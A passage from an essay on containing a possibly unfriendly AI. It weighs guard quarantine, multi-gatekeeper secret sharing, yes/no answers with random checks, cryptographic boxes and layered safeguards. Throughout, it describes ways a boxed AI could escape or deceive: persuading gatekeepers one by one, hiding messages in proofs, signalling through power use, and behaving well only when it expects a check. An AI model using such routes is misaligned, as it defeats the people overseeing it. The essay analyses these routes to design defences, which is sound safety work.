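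MONA doesn't protect against harm done in a single step. For example, one answer could cause harm if it contained a deadly recipe that looked like a blight spray and the operator approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the AI can't do unacceptable damage in one, but they admit that this could be very restrictive for a strongly superhuman AI. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought those systems were too weak to need it.

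They also warn that the method removes a reason for long-term scheming but doesn't guarantee that none occurs. BoMAI cares only about the current episode because its designers wrote that into its planning rule. But a trained model has whatever aims its training happened to produce. If it first learned from text by people who care about next year, it might care about next year too, even if its rewards never depended on anything after the operator left.

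## Quarantine, shared decisions and narrower channels

A laboratory that can't be sure of its AI's aims can limit the danger from its guards without killing anyone. It can isolate exposed guards when their work ends, which reduces the risk that they carry the AI's ideas outside, but a guard could still release the AI while on duty. Requiring several people to agree to a release makes that harder, though any of them could still leave with the AI's ideas. Narrowing the channel so that guards read less of what the AI produces reduces both risks but makes the AI less useful.

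### Isolating guards after their work ends

A participant in a 2013 forum discussion proposed testing gatekeepers with a fake release button. The gatekeeper and the AI would both think the button opened the box, but pressing it would turn the AI off. The laboratory would treat anyone who pressed it as infected by the AI's arguments and put them into cryogenic sleep until people knew how to build a safe AI. Gatekeepers would consent to the sleep beforehand but wouldn't know that their session was a test.

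The button is the more useful half of this idea because these tests could show what people do when they believe the release is real, which AI-box games can't. If 300 gatekeepers in a row refused to press the button, the laboratory could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 in 100 would give in to that AI. A more capable AI might persuade more of them. The participant also worried that an AI might expect a trick and prepare the gatekeeper to free it some other way.

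Nobody has revived a frozen person, so for now cryogenic sleep would kill the gatekeeper, with only a faint hope of reviving him later. A comfortable house with no telephone would keep him away from other people just as well. The proposal also does not cover the operator with the spray recipe, because he never presses the button.

NASA once isolated people for a similar reason. It quarantined the crews of the first three Moon landings for about three weeks in case they had brought back a lunar germ. The isolation failed almost at once. When Apollo 11's capsule came down in the Pacific in July 1969, a diver opened the hatch to pass in protective suits, and air from the cabin escaped. NASA had considered lifting the closed capsule onto the ship with the astronauts inside but thought this too dangerous for them. The historian Dagomar Degroot found that lunar material later reached about two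 dozen laboratory workers, and concluded in 2023 that the quarantine looked successful only because there was nothing to contain. People who isolated guards would face similar choices between containment and safety, such as whether to take a guard to a hospital if he had a heart attack.

A quarantine that doesn't leak works against germs because infected people eventually fall ill. Suppose 1 traveler in 100 carries an infection, and 99 percent of carriers show symptoms within three weeks. A traveler who is still well after that has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying it. Three weeks would be too short for leprosy, which can take years to appear, but even leprosy has an incubation period. A guard who has memorized a deadly recipe never develops symptoms. If the chance that he would use it was 3 percent when his isolation began, it is still about 3 percent after three uneventful weeks.

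Isolation works better against changed opinions. Most of the AI's effect in the debate experiments had worn off after five to ten months, so a guard who spent a year away from the AI might lose interest in building a copy of it. The operator with the spray recipe would still have it, but the laboratory could use the year to ask what he planned to do at home and have chemists examine the recipe.

Knowledge can also become less dangerous when other people learn it too. In July 1945 Britain detained ten German nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge with hidden microphones. The Allies wanted to know how close Germany had come to a bomb, and to keep the men out of Soviet hands. R. V. Jones, a British intelligence scientist who had suggested the house, later recalled hearing that an American general wanted to shoot them. In August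 the prisoners heard about Hiroshima on the radio, and within a week the American government published a general account of how it had made the bomb. The ten then had much less to give away, and returned to Germany in January 1946.

Isolation hadn't stopped the men from thinking, and about a week after Hiroshima, Heisenberg gave the others a lecture that explained roughly how the bomb worked. When they went home, the Allies relied on controlling what Germany could build, and a 1946 law banned applied nuclear research there. The equivalent for a former guard would be to watch his access to computing power.

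Six months in a country house is a lot to ask of someone, but outsiders might need ten years to catch up with a boxed AI. The hypothetical laboratory exposes 24 people a year, so with ten years of isolation it would eventually house 240. At an illustrative $200,000 per person per year, this would cost $48 million a year. A large AI company could afford that, but it might struggle to find good recruits. A guard who expects to lose ten years to isolation also has a weaker version of the condemned guard's reason to side with the AI.

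The Siracusa Principles offer a way to decide who should be isolated. Legal experts drew them up in 1984 to interpret the limits governments may place on rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under them, a government must use the least restrictive means that achieve its purpose, and it has to justify the restriction, so it couldn't hold a guard merely because he had failed to prove himself harmless.

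By this test, a government may not kill a guard it could safely isolate, or isolate one if it would be enough to monitor his purchases and have him report any advice from the AI. Those lighter measures would probably be enough for an operator who had seen only yes-or-no answers, but one who had memorized a deadly recipe might have to stay in isolation. Knowledge has no incubation period after which the guard could safely be released, so an independent reviewer would have to check regularly whether each guard's secret was still dangerous. The principles are guidance for governments, and a private laboratory couldn't lawfully lock up a guard who changed her mind, whatever she had signed.

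The same test counts against isolation if the laboratory could have kept its guards from learning anything dangerous in the first place.

### Several gatekeepers

Turchin recommends that no single person have the authority to release the AI. If three gatekeepers must all agree, and the AI has an independent one in ten chance of persuading each, its chance of persuading all three is one in a thousand. The earlier calculation for the hypothetical laboratory gave a 55 percent chance that at least one of 80 gatekeepers would give in over ten years, if each had a 1 percent chance of doing so. If the 80 were grouped into 40 pairs, and both members of a pair had to agree to release the AI, the chance would fall to about 0.4 percent, again assuming independence.

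The laboratory can enforce this rule with mathematics. Suppose the code for the release switch is 7. A machine picks a random slope, say 3, and computes the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the three gatekeepers the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two gatekeepers can draw the line and read the code from its height at x = 0, but one gatekeeper alone cannot, because a line can be drawn through a single point and any possible code. If the machine uses a random parabola instead, all three have to take part. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) explains this method of sharing secrets, which in practice uses a finite set of numbers so that one point reveals nothing about the code.

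But the gatekeepers' chances of giving in are probably not independent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the AI has found an argument that works on everyone. Each gatekeeper's total chance of giving in can still be 10 percent, but the chance that all three give in rises to about 5 percent, fifty times the earlier figure. Adding a fourth or a tenth gatekeeper would barely reduce it, and three gatekeepers would be no better than one if every success depended on the same argument.

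Participants in the 2013 discussion suggested that an AI could persuade the weakest gatekeeper first and then use that person as an ally, and that someone who resists a machine might give way to a colleague. Suppose all three gatekeepers must agree to release the AI, and it has a 10 percent chance of persuading each one directly. If each gatekeeper it persuades directly then has a separate 50 percent chance of persuading each of the others, all three agree about 8.2 percent of the time. The chance would be 10 percent with a single gatekeeper and 0.1 percent with three who did not influence each other.

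The obvious remedy is to keep the gatekeepers apart and have them vote separately. One of them could read the transcripts without meeting the other gatekeepers or talking with the AI, and the laboratory could hide this reader's existence from all of them. The AI then couldn't adjust its arguments to the reader's responses. The laboratory could also run several copies of the AI with no shared memory, each talking with a different gatekeeper, and check the transcripts for contradictions. A forum participant objected that a clever AI could work out what its copies would say. That may be true, but each copy would have to guess, and telling the truth is the simplest way to stay consistent.

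Turchin also recommends delays, protection of operators' personal information, and a supervisor for each operator. He compares operators to airline pilots, who make several mistakes an hour but have an accident only about once in a million flights, because a second pilot and other safeguards catch the mistakes. The comparison is too optimistic for a boxed AI, because pilots' mistakes are mostly unintentional, whereas an unfriendly AI would look for a mistake that both the operator and the supervisor would make. Hiding personal information may not help much either, since such information added less than half a point to the AI's effect in the large 2025 persuasion trial.

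Delays seem more promising because they give a gatekeeper time to have the doubts that SoundLogic had only after the game. During the wait, each transcript reader could take one of the AI's arguments and block the release until satisfied that someone had answered it. A skilled persuader can keep up the pressure even with days between conversations, so the AI would have to stay silent until the decision.

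Requiring agreement also makes it harder to release a safe AI. If each of three gatekeepers would independently approve a safe AI nine times out of ten, all three would do so only 73 percent of the time. Requiring only two approvals would raise this to about 97 percent, but an unfriendly AI that wins over each gatekeeper one time in ten would then get out 2.8 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent.

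None of these measures reduces exit risk, and they may increase it. If the laboratory used six gatekeepers and readers in each crew instead of two, it would expose 400 people in ten years instead of 240.

### A laboratory with no release switch

The laboratory could also have no procedure for releasing the AI. In the discussion under *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, a 2014 forum post, one participant pointed out that a nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb mainly because it lacks parts that a bomb needs. Someone replied that leaving things out can make rules safer too, because letting the AI out is much less likely if it is not an official option during some phase of a project.

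In the hypothetical laboratory, this would mean removing the switch, the keys and the cable to the outside. A gatekeeper who came to believe in the AI would then have to persuade somebody to dig a trench, which the outer guards would notice. People who had never talked with the AI could make any later decision about releasing it.

This seems better than choosing an incorruptible gatekeeper, at least while the AI's only job is to answer questions. It wouldn't have stopped the Clinton escape, in which nobody with a key opened a gate. A technician might still bring in a radio transmitter as a favor, and an operator could still carry out a recipe. The drawback is that a safe AI would stay in the box longer.

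### Short answers and checkable ones

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong summarizes methods from *Thinking Inside the Box*, a longer paper he wrote with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. One method is to let the AI answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so that each answer carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. An operator who asked ten questions a day for 90 days would receive at most about 1,400 bits, the equivalent of two or three lines of text. By the earlier estimate, an operator who read full answers could remember over a thousand times as much after thirty shifts.

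With so few bits, the AI would find it very hard to argue for its release or teach anyone a new method. But a single "yes" can do a lot of harm if the question is important enough. If managers ask whether to promote an engineer, the AI could say yes because it expects that engineer to free it later. Armstrong also warns that answers could gradually push human development in a direction the AI prefers, although it can only choose among options that people have thought of. Letting the AI give probabilities to three figures would raise each answer to about 10 bits, but operators might then need fewer follow-up questions.

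An AI limited to yes-or-no answers keeps more of its usefulness than one might expect. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from a list of about a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Chemists with a million candidate molecules could ask whether the best one is in the first half of the list, then keep halving the remaining candidates until they had the AI's choice of drug after twenty questions. They wouldn't get a molecule that nobody had listed, or any explanation of why the drug works.

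They would also have to decide whether to trust the choice. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, then thoroughly checking perhaps a thousand of the answers. The laboratory must pick which answers to check at random, after the AI has given them, so that the AI can't behave well only when it expects a check. If all thousand are right, the share of wrong answers is very probably below 0.3 percent. That is good evidence against frequent errors, but the check wouldn't reliably catch an AI that lies once. If the AI gave 100,000 answers and one was a lie, checking a thousand would have a 1 percent chance of finding it.

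Some answers are so easy to check that the laboratory can check every one. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, however clever the AI that wrote it. But a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and an AI could hide a message in its choice among them. To prevent this, the laboratory could keep the proof in the box and let out only the result of the check. Mathematicians would then learn that the theorem was true but not why, though many of them want a proof mainly to learn why.

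A question with only one correct answer, such as a request for the prime factors of a number in order, is safer. If the AI's answer passes the check, the AI had no choice about what to write. Drug design isn't like this, because many molecules might treat the same infection. Turchin thinks that a very effectively isolated AI would be useful only for abstract mathematics, but the million-molecule example suggests that this is a little too pessimistic.

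### Christiano's cryptographic box

Checking an AI's answers is useless if the AI can send a message by another route, such as the generator's power meter. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed closing these routes with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program while the program, its data and its results stay encrypted.

The laboratory would encrypt the AI and run it encrypted, far from the key. After the AI had produced an encrypted answer, the laboratory would destroy the AI. It would then run an automatic test on the encrypted answer and decrypt a single bit showing whether the answer had passed. The laboratory would decrypt the answer itself only if it had passed.

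If nobody can break the encryption with a feasible amount of computing, the AI can't send a detectable signal through the other routes either. Suppose it could make the power meter move in a recognizable way. Somebody watching the meter could then tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, and would have broken the encryption. The argument depends on an unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, and on keeping the key out of the AI's reach.

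Christiano originally wanted an unfriendly AI to design a friendly one, which a computer would certify before anyone used it. A commenter thought it very unlikely that people would learn to certify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly AI themselves. In reply, someone conceded that the test was the weak point but defended the quarantine. Both seem right, since the encryption could stop the AI from signaling through the meter, but a deadly recipe that passed the test would still reach an operator.

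The box helps guards because nobody is exposed to the AI while it is running. The person who holds the key is a kind of gatekeeper who has never talked with the AI. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) warns that a single key holder would have a dangerous amount of power, and describes how several nations or institutions could share the key, so that a minimum number of them would have to agree to decrypt anything.

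The post's main objection is the cost of homomorphic encryption, which it estimates slows a computation by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. An answer that normally takes a minute would take between 17 hours and nearly two years. The post also reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds instead of nanoseconds, a slowdown in the billions that falls outside its estimated range. Better hardware might eventually reduce the factor to between 10 and 100, but a company that paid even ten times as much for computing would struggle to compete with one that didn't.

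*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes a method that needs less computation. It splits the AI among three computers, using random lines like the one that hid the release code. Each number in the program has its own line, and each computer holds one point on it. To add two hidden numbers, each computer adds its own points. Multiplication also requires them to exchange messages, because multiplying two lines gives a parabola that has to be turned back into a line. No single computer holds enough to reveal anything about the AI, even to someone with unlimited computing power, so the method's security doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

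In a demonstration with the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that turn on and off, this method was only about three times slower than normal. But the demonstration kept all three sets of points on one machine. In a real box, the computers would have to be far apart so that signals couldn't leak between them, and the post recommends at least a kilometer. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel that far, long enough for a 3-gigahertz processor to complete 10,000 cycles. Sending many messages at once helps, but nobody has shown that a large AI would run at a useful speed this way.

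The method also assumes that the three computers don't pool their points, since any two could reconstruct the AI. If each computer has its own operator, the laboratory again depends on people, because any two of them could collude, though they will not have read anything the AI wrote to persuade them.

### Whether layers of safeguards could hold

Each of these measures has gaps, so a careful laboratory would combine them. Turchin models such a combination on nuclear power plants, with four levels of defense: a safe design, monitoring that stops the AI when it turns against its owners, isolation, and emergency measures outside. Enough poor safeguards would add up to a fairly good one if they failed independently. He calculates that if 30 such measures each fail nine times out of ten, the chance that all of them fail together is 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2 percent.

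Like the calculation for three gatekeepers, this one is weak because it assumes that the measures fail independently. Suppose the 30 measures fall into five groups of six, and the measures in each group always fail together, perhaps because they depend on the same guard. The chance of total failure is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. A laboratory should therefore prefer measures that fail for different reasons. A hidden reader and a second gatekeeper may both fall for the same argument, which would have no effect on a physical wall.

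Turchin would use his layers to keep a human-level AI from becoming a superintelligence, which he doesn't think they would hold. Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025), of the research organization RAND, are more hopeful in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They hypothesize that even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory, and that engineers can base safeguards on those limits. They want safeguards that slow an attacker down, force it to use more resources and make it easier to detect, but they don't expect perfect containment.

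In one example, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt stronger codes. Finally they use a one-time pad, which is a truly random key as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every message of that length is equally likely, so greater intelligence doesn't help AIvan read it.

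But Alice and Bob both know the message, and AIvan could try to get it from one of them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is never certain to work and that each attempt may expose the AI. They recommend requiring several people to authorize an action and splitting secrets among them.

The chance of detection matters a great deal when an AI can keep trying to persuade its guards. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. If nobody reports the failed attempts, the AI will almost certainly succeed eventually. If half of all attempts instead lead the guard to report the AI, and the laboratory then shuts it down for good, its chance of persuading a guard before being reported is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one in six. If it has to persuade three guards separately, its chance is one in 216. These figures hold only if guards recognize the attempts and managers believe their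 reports, which is least likely when the AI is patient and useful.

Critics of the RAND argument point out that people have already defeated many of the safeguards it relies on. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges, and someone can get past the shielding around a room by talking an employee into opening the door. Critics also doubt there would be time to improve the safeguards if AI advanced quickly. RAND's report is mainly about defending infrastructure from a superintelligence, so the defenders it describes would have to protect power stations, weapons and water supplies all over the world. As long as the AI is still inside, a laboratory with one building and twelve guards has a much easier job.

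The critics are right not to expect a safeguard that has failed against people to hold against a superintelligence without major changes. But past failures don't show that every safeguard must fail. Nobody has broken a properly used one-time pad, for example. On its web page *Planning and Preparedness*, RAND still asks which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.
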